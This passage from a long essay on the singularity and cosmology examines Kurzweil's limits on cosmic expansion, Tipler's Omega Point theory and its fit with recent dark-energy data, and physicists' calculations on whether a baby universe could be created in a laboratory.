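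If people start expanding at the speed of light on the day the 213 doublings begin, after 213 years they will have reached everything within 213 light-years, roughly 10³⁵ kilograms of stars and gas. Turning all of it into Kurzweil's cold computers would give them about 10⁷⁷ calculations per second, ten trillion times too few. Raising the computers' speed from 10⁴² calculations per second per kilogram to Lloyd's limit would add only 29 doublings and still leave them short by a factor of about 10,000.

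They could still reach 10⁹⁰ eventually. With cold computers, they would need all the ordinary matter within roughly a billion light-years, which would take about a billion years to reach. If every kilogram computed at Lloyd's limit, the matter within several thousand light-years would be enough. In both cases, exponential growth would have ended long before they reached 10⁹⁰.

Sandberg adds that growth in knowledge, culture and other things people value may not need ever more matter, so it is less obvious that this growth has to slow down. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, but the limit is very high, at around 10⁴³ bits for a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of one metre. This point doesn't help Kurzweil much, though, because he measures progress in calculations per second, which require matter and energy.

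Filling the *entire* universe is harder still. The expansion of space is speeding up, and most of the galaxies we can see are already so far away that nothing leaving today, even at the speed of light, would ever reach them. By current estimates, only about 5% of the observable universe's volume is still within reach.

### Kurzweil on the speed of light

Kurzweil expected intelligence to expand at the greatest speed at which information can travel. He wrote that how quickly it filled the universe would depend on whether the speed of light is truly fixed. He called getting around this limit "highly speculative", but thought that if there were even a subtle exception, a vast future intelligence would find a way to exploit it.

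He gave two possible exceptions. One came from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in West Africa two billion years ago. Physicists who studied its remains reported that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 100 million. Kurzweil inferred that the speed of light might have risen by the same proportion. The evidence for this is weak, because later studies of the reactor found no clear change, and a change in the constant wouldn't show that the speed of light was responsible. A rise of that size would shorten the 2.5-million-year trip to Andromeda by only about six weeks, but Kurzweil hoped engineers could greatly amplify whatever had caused the rise.

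The other possibility was a wormhole, a shortcut between distant parts of space. In his answer to Edge's *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it?* (2005), Kurzweil argued that a wormhole would not have to be big enough for people. An opening a few thousandths of a millimetre wide would let through information and tiny robots, which could build whatever was needed at the other end. He cited an estimate by Sandberg that a wormhole one nanometre wide could carry 10⁶⁹ bits per second. But nobody has observed a wormhole, and the known designs for holding one open require negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce in anything close to the amounts needed. A network of wormholes might also allow messages to be sent into the past, which is why Nielsen thought faster-than-light signals were very probably impossible.

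Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, argued that intelligence overcomes physical forces by manipulating them, as an aeroplane overcomes gravity, without repealing any laws. If the speed-of-light limit is a basic law with no exceptions, however, intelligence will have nothing to manipulate, and the sixth epoch will be slow. The 2045 date for the singularity would be unaffected, because Kurzweil says that his forecasts for it don't rely on faster-than-light travel.

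### Other universes and the meaning of the word

At the end of the book, Kurzweil turns to the third grade of godlike technology. He writes that if our descendants could create and colonise other universes, their intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level. He compares this to a singularity in mathematics, using the example of y = 1/x, which exceeds any finite number as x approaches zero.

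On this argument, the singularity would fully deserve its name only if people could make universes. Kurzweil doesn't change his definition to require this, and he calls the idea speculative. But even the ability to make universes wouldn't be enough for the comparison with the function 1/x to hold. Suppose a civilisation made one new universe every billion years, for ever. The number of universes would eventually pass any given figure, but it would be finite on every date, and no date would stand out. The function 1/x, by contrast, passes every finite value before x reaches zero. To match it, the civilisation would have to make universes at shorter and shorter intervals, so that it finished infinitely many before a particular date.

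Exponential growth, unlike von Foerster's population curve, does not reach infinity at a finite date. Walsh makes the same point by comparing 2ᵗ, which equals 2 when t is 1, with 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. He adds that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence appears to explode depends on how we measure it.

The location of what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", where slow growth seems to become explosive, depends on the range of the graph. On a graph of 2ᵗ that runs to t = 10, the curve seems to take off at around 7. If the graph runs to 100, the curve looks flat at 7 and seems to take off at around 97. Kurzweil concedes that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The break in history would exist only from the point of view of people with today's limited minds.

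Some of his examples do suggest a real singular point. He wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, by 2014, and then the same amount again in only seven years. The historian Michael Bess objects that nobody could keep this up in practice. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, follows the sequence onwards and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the interval halved each time, the total would be

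14 + 7 + 3½ + … = 28 years,

and progress would have to become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's underlying claim is that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which is different. On that assumption the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep shrinking, but too slowly to add up to a finite total, so progress never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil also thinks that computing grows faster than exponentially, because successful technologies attract more investment. In the equations behind this, which Sandberg examines, Kurzweil assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by resources, and that resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. The result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It is still finite on every date. Sandberg asks why greater knowledge wouldn't also increase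 the resources. If it did, the equations would generally reach infinity at a finite time.

The difference between the two outcomes can be very small. Write X for knowledge and X′ for the rate at which it grows. Sandberg gives these two cases:

X′ = X(1 + log X), which leads to X = exp(eᵗ − 1)

X′ = X(1 + (log X)²), which leads to X = exp(tan t)

In the first case, X is finite at every time. The second case differs only in that the logarithm is squared, but this makes X become infinite when t reaches π/2, or about 1.57.

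Kurzweil discussed this choice with Vinge and Moravec, and argued for a single logarithm. He reasoned that as a network such as the internet grows, its value to each user rises only logarithmically. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any faster kind of growth, including a model with a true mathematical singularity.

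## Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, built a theory around infinite information, which Kurzweil tentatively ruled out. Tipler argues that the universe will stop expanding and collapse, and that life will process an infinite amount of information before the collapse ends. He calls the final state the Omega Point. It would be a singularity in the physicist's sense, an edge where space and time end.

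Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow published an early version of the Omega Point theory in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Tipler set out the full theory in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), describing it as a testable physical theory of a God who will one day raise everyone from the dead.

### What Tipler took from Teilhard

The name "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard predicted that human minds, crowded together on a round Earth, would eventually converge on a single point, which he identified with God. This Omega Point would escape death and lie at the boundary of time rather than within it. Teilhard compared it to the tip of a cone, where the shrinking cross-sections suddenly become a point.

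Teilhard thought people would converge only if they had nowhere else to go, and in 1951 he dismissed space colonisation as a way to evade the mystical ending he expected. Tipler keeps the convergence, the escape from death and the Omega Point's place at the end of time, but replaces the Earth with the whole universe. He assumes that the universe is "closed", meaning it has a finite volume but no edge, just as a sphere's surface has a finite area but no edge.

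Tipler credits the content of his theory to Freeman Dyson, who in 1979 calculated what life would have to do to survive forever in a universe that never stops expanding. Dyson wrote only a paragraph about closed universes, which eventually collapse, because he thought everything in them would fry. Tipler thought the collapse could supply the energy life would need.

### Steering the collapse

Tipler defines life as information preserved by natural selection, whatever it is made of. He and Barrow pointed out that cars are alive by this definition. For life to last forever, it must process information until the end of time, and the total amount processed must be infinite. The amount it stores must also grow without limit, because a computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states and would eventually repeat itself.

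In Tipler's scenario, self-replicating robot probes carry life from star to star until it fills the universe, shortly after the universe reaches its maximum size and begins to collapse. He estimated that the collapse would begin about 10¹⁸ years from now, roughly 70 million times the universe's present age.

Life could not stop the collapse, but Tipler thinks it could control its shape by using chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance grows exponentially. His example is a butterfly that flies one metre and thereby moves the Earth to the opposite side of its orbit 500 million years later. The arithmetic works. A half-gram butterfly makes the Earth recoil by about 10⁻²⁸ metres, and Tipler says that disturbances to the Earth's position double every 3.5 million years. To reach the width of the orbit, 3 × 10¹¹ metres, the disturbance has to double about 131 times:

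131 × 3.5 million years ≈ 460 million years.

Other butterflies would push the Earth in other directions, so life could steer the universe only by acting together everywhere. Light would have time to reach the far side of the universe only once before the collapse began, which is too slow for civilisations to coordinate by signal. Tipler expects them to act together anyway, because if the universe is nearly uniform, it will start to collapse faster in the same direction everywhere, and each civilisation will see which direction to favour.

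The uneven collapse provides energy because radiation heats up when space contracts. If the universe shrinks in one direction while staying the same size in the other two, radiation arriving from the shrinking direction becomes hotter than the rest. Life can use this temperature difference as a source of energy, as plants use the difference between the hot Sun and the cold sky. The energy ultimately comes from gravity. Gravitational energy is negative and falls without limit as the universe shrinks, so the energy available to life can rise without limit.

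Squashing the universe also keeps its parts in contact. In most collapsing universes, light eventually no longer has time to cross from one region to another, and the regions permanently lose contact. But if the universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 in one direction only, light can travel all the way around it in that direction. Life would then have to squash the universe in a second direction, then in the third, and repeat the sequence infinitely many times. Every place would stay in contact with every other, and spacetime would end in a single point. The physicist Charles Misner proposed a similar sequence for the beginning of the universe but gave it up because it was so improbable, whereas Tipler thinks life would force it to happen during the collapse.

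### Infinitely many thoughts in a finite time

Measured by a clock, the collapse takes a finite time. Infinitely many thoughts can still fit into it if they keep getting faster. Suppose that the first thought takes half a second, the second a quarter, and the *n*th 1/2ⁿ seconds. The time taken by the first *n* thoughts is

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds.

The total time is always less than one second, so infinitely many thoughts are finished within a second and none is the last. Someone who measured time by counting thoughts would live forever.

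A smoothly rising rate can have the same effect. If the universe ends at time T and life has 1/(T − t) thoughts per second at time t, the number of thoughts between time 0 and time t is

ln [T / (T − t)],

which goes to infinity as t approaches T. (The rate has the same form as von Foerster's population curve.) But an infinite rate is not always enough. At 1/√(T − t) thoughts per second, the rate still becomes infinite at T, but the total is only 2√T.

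Tipler therefore has to show that the rate rises fast enough. Storing a bit of information takes an amount of energy proportional to the temperature, so each bit becomes more expensive as the universe heats up. Write s for the time remaining, T − t. By his calculation, the energy available grows as 1/s, so the power grows as 1/s², while the average temperature grows only as 1/s^(1/3). Dividing power by temperature gives the rate at which life can store bits:

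(1/s²) ÷ (1/s^(1/3)) = 1/s^(5/3).

The total then grows as 1/s^(2/3), which becomes infinite as s reaches zero.

The mathematics is sound, but it requires general relativity to hold for arbitrarily short times. Most physicists expect the theory to fail at around the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. In the halving example, the 144th thought would be shorter than that. At a rate of 1/(T − t), a civilisation with one second left would have only about 100 more thoughts before its last Planck time. Tipler's own formula allows more, with the total growing about 10²⁹-fold over the same period, but that total is still finite.

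Tipler assumed that well-established laws hold in all circumstances until an experiment shows otherwise. This is reasonable in most of physics, but in this case nobody knows the relevant law, because there is no established theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

### God and the resurrection of the dead

Near the end, life would fill all of space, control all matter and energy, and store an unlimited amount of information. Tipler therefore calls it omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient. He also considers the Omega Point a person, because life near the end could easily run a program that could converse like a human being.

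These words usually mean more. Tipler's God could not stop the collapse or break a law of physics. Infinite information also doesn't have to include everything, just as an infinite list of even numbers leaves out all the odd ones. Tipler argues that nothing would be missing, because light from every past event would eventually reach the Omega Point. But he admits that he ignored how matter can block or scramble light.

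His argument for resurrection doesn't depend on these records. For a human body, the physical limit on stored information is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible states of a human being is therefore finite, at roughly

10^(10⁴⁵).

With enough memory, life could simulate every possible human being, including everyone who has died. Tipler also considers simulating every possible version of the visible universe, which would take about 10^(10¹²³) bits. That much memory would become available only in the last 10^(−10¹²³) seconds, a period far shorter than the Planck time. He thinks a less exact copy of a person would be good enough, and that life could make one much earlier.

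Tipler believes that a person's identity lies in their pattern, so a perfect copy of you is you. Anyone who thinks survival requires physical continuity would say the copy is someone new. Tipler's method would also create vast numbers of people who never lived, including people with your character but false memories. He accepts this because he believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he takes to imply that all possible people exist somewhere.

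Tipler also assumes that a person is a kind of computer program. If consciousness depends on living tissue, life could carry out every step of the plan and the simulated people would still feel nothing.

### Other premises and predictions

In 1994, Tipler assumed that life would survive to the end of time, called this assumption the Eternal Life Postulate, and worked out what the universe would have to be like for it to be true. This is a legitimate way to get predictions, but our wish to survive is not evidence for the postulate.

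Steering the universe is also harder than the butterfly example suggests. Chaos lets small pushes have large effects, but producing a particular effect requires extremely accurate measurements, because errors grow as quickly as deliberate pushes. Life would have to guide the universe from one squashed shape to the next in the right order. Tipler wrote in his appendix that this requires the changes between shapes to be chaotic, and that nobody knew whether they were, though he predicted that they would be.

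Some of Tipler's other predictions were easier to check. He predicted that the top quark, then undiscovered, would have a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV, and its measured mass of about 173 GeV is within that range. He predicted 220 ± 20 GeV for the Higgs boson, but physicists at CERN discovered it in 2012 with a mass of about 125 GeV. Tipler chose the heaviest Higgs that he thought physics allowed because it would best help life slow the universe's collapse while life moved its information out of ordinary matter.

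Tipler also predicted that the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding now, would be at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Measurements give about 67 to 74. He had assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion, which would make the age of the universe about two thirds of 1 divided by the Hubble constant. A value of 45 then gives 14.5 billion years, while 70 gives 9.3 billion, which is less than the age of the oldest stars. The higher value fits the ages of the stars if the expansion has been speeding up.

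### The accelerating universe

In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 68% of the content of the universe (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy never changes and the universe expands for ever. Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) presents the 1998 discovery as the problem for Tipler's theory, which needs a universe that collapses.

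Tipler agrees that endless acceleration would refute the theory. He and Barrow had already shown in 1986 that life would eventually die out in such a universe. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, replied that life would end the acceleration.

The Higgs field fills all of space and, in Tipler's account, has an enormous negative energy, which a positive cosmological constant almost exactly cancels. He argues that the cancellation would be perfect if the field were in its lowest state, but that the universe's excess of matter over antimatter keeps it slightly above. In his view, the small remainder is dark energy. He expects future civilisations to want to convert matter entirely into energy, because fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7% of its mass. As they use up the matter, he argues, the Higgs field will settle into its lowest state, the expansion of the universe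 will stop accelerating, and the universe will collapse. Tipler had made an earlier version of this argument in *Genesis* (2001), and he repeated it in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007).

Civilisations would have to destroy matter throughout the universe, but Tipler estimates that our descendants can never travel beyond about 10 billion light-years while the universe's expansion is accelerating. He concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one for each region of that size, and that they will all destroy matter too. Nobody has observed matter turning into energy by the process he describes, and cosmologists have no evidence that the amount of dark energy depends on the amount of matter.

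Tipler's confidence comes from an argument about black holes. Quantum mechanics implies that information about the past is never destroyed, a principle called unitarity. Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole would destroy information if it evaporated completely, and in a universe that expanded forever, every black hole would evaporate. Tipler concludes that the universe cannot expand forever, and therefore that life must survive to make it collapse.

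The astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, did not accept Hawking's argument. Hawking had given it up in 2004. Tipler answered that all the other proposals for preserving the information require new laws of physics, while his does not. But physicists already have reason to expect new laws where both gravity and quantum mechanics matter. A new law about black holes seems much easier to believe than a guarantee that many civilisations will survive and use up all their matter.

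### Could the universe collapse anyway?

Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which surveys galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that dark energy is weakening. If it weakened enough, the universe might collapse, as Tipler's theory requires, without any help from life.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w is always −1. To test for change, they usually fit the formula

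w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) collects recent results. DESI's data, combined with the afterglow of the Big Bang and one set of exploding stars, gave w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.86. This differs from a constant by 4.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tries.

The evidence has since become weaker. Another analysis used a recalibrated version of the same set of stars and found 3.2 standard deviations, or about one chance in 700. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) reports 2.8 with a different set, and the figure fell to 2.1 when the DESI team replaced its measurements of nearer galaxies with those of an older survey. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) concludes that there is no clear evidence for either constant or changing dark energy.

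In November 2026, experts still disagreed. Schilling quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced that the universe is expanding differently than expected, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou as confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. According to *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026), measurements of the expansion cannot settle whether any such difference comes from changing dark energy or from gravity working differently than we thought.

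Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe may not collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) considers three possible futures. Dark energy might recover its strength, it might fade almost to nothing, or its density might become negative. Only negative dark energy leads to a collapse. DESI's formula, taken literally, describes fading. When the universe has doubled in size, a is 2 and

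w = −0.75 − 0.86 × (1 − 2) ≈ 0.1.

Dark energy would no longer push galaxies apart, but its density would stay above zero. If space is flat, the universe would keep expanding forever at a slowing rate. If space is very slightly closed, as Tipler supposed, the fading could be enough for gravity to eventually halt the expansion. Current measurements aren't precise enough to rule out a curvature as small as the one he proposed. But the formula describes the past, and dark energy may not follow it in future.

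In some models, the density does become negative. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) describes one in which a very light particle called an axion produces today's acceleration and for now outweighs a negative cosmological constant. According to Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026), this model predicts that expansion will stop in 11 billion years and the universe will end in about 20 billion. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fits a different model to the data and finds a 93.8% preference for a future in which the energy of empty space becomes negative, which may lead to collapse. That percentage assumes the model is right, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse.

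A collapse this soon would probably not produce Tipler's Omega Point. Light leaving the Earth today would cover only a few tens of billions of light-years, measured on today's scale, before the universe ended. If the universe is closed, its far side must be hundreds of billions of light-years away, or astronomers would have noticed the curvature. Life from Earth therefore could not fill the universe in time to steer its collapse. Without steering, the collapse would almost certainly be an ordinary one, in which regions lose contact with each other and life burns up.

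### A singularity with no "after"

Sandberg's list of meanings of "technological singularity" includes "infinite progress", in which progress in some area becomes infinite in a finite time. He says few people, if any, find this plausible, and mentions Tipler as a possible exception. But Sandberg notes that the time is finite only in clock time. Beings who lived through the collapse would never experience reaching the end, and there is no "after".

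The Omega Point differs from the technological singularity other writers describe because nobody can do anything after it. Vinge's singularity, for example, begins a new era, and people can ask what posthuman beings will do in it. Any godlike technology has to come before the Omega Point, and some is necessary because life has to reshape the whole universe to get there. A universe might conceivably collapse to a single point by chance, without technology, but then nobody would have processed infinite information on the way. Tipler's singularity therefore requires control over spacetime, whereas Kurzweil expects power on an astronomical scale to result from his.

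The Omega Point is better understood as a separate subject than as a rival definition of the Singularity. Tipler wrote in 1994 that computers would probably match human intelligence within a century, and he did not call that event a singularity. The Singularity and the Omega Point could also happen independently. Superhuman machines might appear this century even if the universe expands for ever and never reaches an Omega Point. Life might also reach the Omega Point after spreading and learning at a steady pace for 10¹⁸ years, with no sudden turning point.

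Teilhard's original idea is closer to a technological singularity than Tipler's version is. It concerns a change in humanity on Earth that comes about as people communicate more. Sandberg lists Teilhard under "phase transition", the meaning of "singularity" on his list that is closest to Transcension.

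## Could anyone make a universe?

Tipler's civilisations would reshape the universe they live in. Other writers hope to make new universes, by which they mean at least three different projects: running a simulated world on a computer, changing the laws of physics in part of this universe, or starting a baby universe, a region of space that inflates and separates from ours. These projects rely on different physics and would give their makers very different amounts of control.

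News reports use the word even more loosely. Capella (2026), in *'Time was speeding up, slowing down, or even stopping'*, describes a physicist's "mini-universe", but it is a cloud of ultracold atoms for studying how time might emerge inside a closed quantum system, and making it created no new space.

### Lem's engineered worlds

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem distinguished two technologies for engineering worlds. "Phantomatics" would feed artificial sensations to a real person's brain, as virtual reality now does crudely. "Cosmogonic engineering" would create worlds with their own inhabitants, who would know no other reality. Lem imagined a designer giving these inhabitants an afterlife inside the machine, though those still alive could not check that it existed.

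The makers of a simulated world could watch any event in it, change its laws, or stop it and start again. But the world would run on a computer in our universe, so the limits on computers would apply to it. Lloyd estimated that the matter in the universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, so an exact simulation of everything we can see would need a computer with about as much matter. In practice, the makers would have to simulate something smaller or less detailed.

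Simulation therefore needs a lot of well-organised matter but no control over spacetime, so even its grandest versions belong to the second grade of godlike technology. An ordinary video game is already a small simulated world, so a definition of the singularity based on simulation would need a threshold, such as conscious inhabitants. Whether a program can be conscious is as uncertain here as in Tipler's resurrection.

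### Changing the laws of this universe

One of the powers in Broderick's Vastening is rewriting physical law, which makes most sense as changing the state of a field in some region. Physicists have studied one way this could happen. A field can rest in a "false vacuum", a state that survives small disturbances even though it doesn't have the lowest possible energy, like a ball in a hollow partway up a hill. Quantum mechanics gives the field a small chance of tunnelling through the energy barrier to the lowest-energy state, the "true vacuum". If it does, a bubble of true vacuum appears and soon grows at almost the speed of light. Inside the bubble, particles could have different masses and forces could have different strengths.

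Our own vacuum may be a false one. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) mentions that physicists have used measurements of the Higgs boson to investigate this. If our vacuum is false, anyone who started a bubble would destroy themselves and everything else it reached. Nobody could outrun the bubble, and it would arrive with almost no warning.

Starting vacuum decay would also be hard. Physicists have suggested that small black holes could trigger it. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026) estimates that they would make the decay exponentially faster than in empty space, but that the rate would still be exponentially small. Vacuum decay would change the laws of physics across a growing part of the universe, but no known method would let anyone choose the new laws, and the people who started it would have no time to use the result.

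### Ten kilograms of false vacuum

A baby universe would also involve a false vacuum, but in a tiny region surrounded by ordinary space. Alan Guth's *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* explains why such a region might grow into a universe. Guth, an American physicist, proposed the theory of inflation, according to which our universe expanded exponentially for a very short time near its beginning.

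Ordinary matter thins out as it expands. False vacuum doesn't, because its density ρ depends only on the state of the field. Imagine a chamber full of it with a piston at one end. Pulling the piston out to add a volume ΔV creates new false vacuum with energy ρc²ΔV, and whoever pulls has to supply that energy. The false vacuum must therefore be pulling back, which means that its pressure is negative:

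p = −ρc²

In general relativity, pressure contributes to gravity as well as mass. The attraction that slows an expanding space is proportional to

ρ + 3p/c² = ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ.

The minus sign means that gravity inside the false vacuum is repulsive, so the region expands exponentially.

Guth's example uses an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV, at which some theories unify the forces of particle physics. A region about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres across, with a mass of about 10 kilograms, would be enough to start inflation. Without inflation, assembling the visible universe as it was one second after the Big Bang would take about 10⁶² kilograms of particles. Inflation can start with so little because, as the region grows, the energy of its contents rises while its gravitational energy, which is negative, falls by the same amount.

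Ten kilograms of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly what the world uses in half a day. The main difficulty is compressing it into a region about a hundred billion times narrower than a proton, where it would be more than 10⁵⁹ times denser than an atomic nucleus. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider reach about 14,000 GeV, roughly one seven-billionth of Guth's energy scale.

The mass also depends on which version of inflation is correct. Andrei Linde's *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* gives a formula in which the mass falls with the square of the energy scale, because a denser false vacuum can inflate from a smaller region. Linde's estimate at Guth's scale is about 100 kilograms. At the Planck energy, 10⁵ times higher, it becomes

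100 kg ÷ (10⁵)² = 10⁻⁸ kg,

or a hundredth of a milligram. That is the energy in about 25 litres of petrol, but the makers would have to squeeze it into a space around 10⁻³³ centimetres wide.

### The obstacle of 1987

Even if a future civilisation could handle such densities, it would face a puzzle about which way the edge of the region would move. The pressure is zero outside and enormously negative inside, so the wall between them should move inwards. Yet the false vacuum inside should be inflating.

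Guth, Steven Blau and Eduardo Guendelman solved this problem for a spherical bubble. Space bends so strongly that a large bubble expands into new space of its own instead of taking up room in the old space. The bubble resembles a balloon attached to a flat sheet by a narrow neck. On the balloon's side of the neck, a push towards the false vacuum expands the wall instead of shrinking it.

The radius of the bubble behaves like the position of a ball rolling towards a hill, with the bubble's mass setting the ball's energy. A bubble lighter than a critical mass, about 10 kilograms in Guth's example, grows from nothing, stops and collapses, like a ball that rolls back down. A heavier one gets over the top and grows without limit. (A light bubble could also exist on the far side of the hill, where it would shrink from an infinite size to a minimum and then grow again.)

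The heavy bubble looks like what a universe-maker needs. But Edward Farhi and Alan Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, proved that it would have to begin with a singularity. The argument goes as follows:

1. If a spherical shell in ordinary space gives off a flash, the light travelling outwards spreads and the light travelling inwards converges.
2. In a large enough region of false vacuum, space expands so fast that both sets of light rays spread.
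3. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that if both sets converge, as they do inside a collapsing star, a singularity must follow. The same theorem with time reversed implies that if both sets spread, there must have been a singularity beforehand.
4. Any bubble that grows past the critical size must therefore have come from a singularity.

The Big Bang may have started with one, but Guth points out that there don't seem to be any initial singularities available today.

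The proof assumes that the bubble is spherical and that the space around it becomes flat at large distances. It also assumes that energy and pressure satisfy

T_μν k^μ k^ν ≥ 0

for every direction k in which light can travel. For a uniform substance, this means that ρc² + p is never negative. False vacuum only just qualifies, because its energy density and its pressure add up to exactly zero. Nearly all classical theories of matter obey the condition too, and Farhi and Guth called the need for a singularity an apparently "insurmountable obstacle".

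There were two possible ways around this obstacle. One was a non-spherical bubble, which the proof did not cover, though Guth suspected that the obstacle would still apply. Quantum mechanics was more promising, because some quantum states violate the energy condition and Penrose's theorem relies on classical equations.

### Tunnelling past the obstacle

Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, investigated a quantum method. The makers would first produce a bubble below the critical mass, which would expand slowly enough not to require an initial singularity. Under classical physics, the bubble would reach its maximum size and collapse. But it might tunnel through an energy barrier and reappear as a larger bubble of the same mass, which would keep growing into a new universe.

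The odds were hard to calculate. One method failed because of the way it divided spacetime into moments. The other required a four-dimensional shape connecting the small bubble to the large one, but the shape they found was not a proper space. They named it a "pseudomanifold", made up a rule for handling it, and conjectured that the rule gave roughly the right probability. Guth reports that another group got the same answer by a different method that avoided this problem.

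On this calculation, the probability is roughly e^(−N), where

N ≈ (expansion time of the false vacuum ÷ Planck time)².

At Guth's energy scale, the expansion time is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ seconds and the Planck time is 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, so N is around 10¹⁹. Guth considered odds this small equivalent to zero in a laboratory. N shrinks as the bubble approaches the critical mass. It would also be far smaller near the Planck energy, where he thought the process might be possible.

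Linde had two objections. The calculation treats the bubble's wall as extremely thin, which doesn't fit the standard versions of inflation. It also assumes the small bubble already exists. The only way Linde knew to make one was to heat a region until the field changed state. In realistic theories, the hot gas would then contain much more energy than the false vacuum, and the bubble would behave differently.

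He made his own rough estimate of the chance that random fluctuations in a hot region would produce an inflating patch directly. In one simple model, the probability is at most about

exp(−π² / λ^(3/4)),

where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. Guth gives 10⁻¹² as the value that would explain the origin of galaxies, which makes the exponent about −10¹⁰. If λ were close to 1, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. Linde notes that a theory can contain several fields, and that the one with the strongest interaction determines how easily universes form, so the larger number isn't ruled out. But it would require heating the region to nearly the Planck temperature. He also warned that the patch might collapse, or that it might start inflating too early and push away the fluctuations it needed to finish forming.

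*On Constructing Baby Universes and Black Holes* (2007) raises a more basic doubt. Quantum violations of the energy condition last only a short time, so nobody can calculate whether the baby universe would exist, let alone what it would be like. On this view, physicists can't show that making one is possible, though they haven't ruled it out.

### Calculations up to 2026

Computer simulations can now follow an inflating patch in much more detail. In *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) simulated spherical patches of different sizes in a space that becomes flat far away. Patches with a radius below about 2.5 times the natural length scale of inflation collapsed into black holes. Larger ones inflated, and patches around twice that size came close to the full 60 "e-folds", an expansion in distances by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. When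 a patch inflated, a narrow throat formed between it and the outside, which would eventually pinch off and leave a baby universe.

These simulations don't overcome the 1987 obstacle, because their patches were already expanding at the start. Brady and colleagues say they know of no basic principle that would justify this choice. If the patch were contracting at the start, inflation would always fail unless something violated the energy condition.

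Lavrelashvili and Lehners (2026), in *Birth of Inflationary Universes via Wineglass Wormholes and their No-Boundary Relatives*, studied quantum tunnelling with different ingredients. Their solutions describe a new universe forming from flat space through a wormhole shaped like a wineglass. The bowl becomes the new universe, which starts out slightly larger than the minimum size needed to inflate, and the stem connects it to the old space. Holding the stem open requires a field with a kind of charge, which can come from hypothetical particles called axions or from an unusual form of magnetic field.

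The most probable solutions have the least charge and the thinnest stems. With no charge, the stem disappears, leaving ordinary flat space and an unconnected universe that came from nothing. It is hard to see how anyone in the flat space could claim to have made that universe. Lavrelashvili and Lehners say that physicists haven't settled how to calculate probabilities in this field. They are also puzzled that such wormholes could apparently connect any two places around us, and suggest that the wormholes may not exist.

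Ansoldi and colleagues list some practical proposals. A future collider might set off inflation inside a magnetic monopole, a particle that some theories predict but nobody has found. The energy needed might be within reach if gravity is stronger than expected at tiny distances, as certain unconfirmed ideas from string theory suggest.

### What the makers would see

From the outside, a baby universe looks like a black hole. *How to create a universe* quotes Farhi and Guth, who wrote that making a universe is "necessarily associated with the production of a black hole". The throat connecting the two universes closes, and the new one keeps expanding in its own space without pushing aside anything in the old one.

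*Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) describes a similar process that might have happened naturally in the early universe. An outside observer would see a region collapse into a black hole, while an observer inside would see an inflating universe with no black hole in it.

The makers might have little time to observe the black hole. If a 10-kilogram black hole evaporates as Hawking predicted, it lasts less than a tenth of a trillionth of a second and releases as much energy as 200 million tonnes of TNT, four times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A black hole made from Linde's hundredth of a milligram would release only as much as about 200 kilograms of TNT. Ansoldi and colleagues mention a proposal that a black hole with a universe inside would emit radiation at a different rate from an empty one. That difference would be the makers' only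 evidence of success, and Ansoldi and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone running the collider could detect it.

### Creating without controlling

The makers of a baby universe couldn't enter, observe or steer it. They might be able to influence its laws by choosing the kind of false vacuum they started with, but they would never find out whether this had worked.

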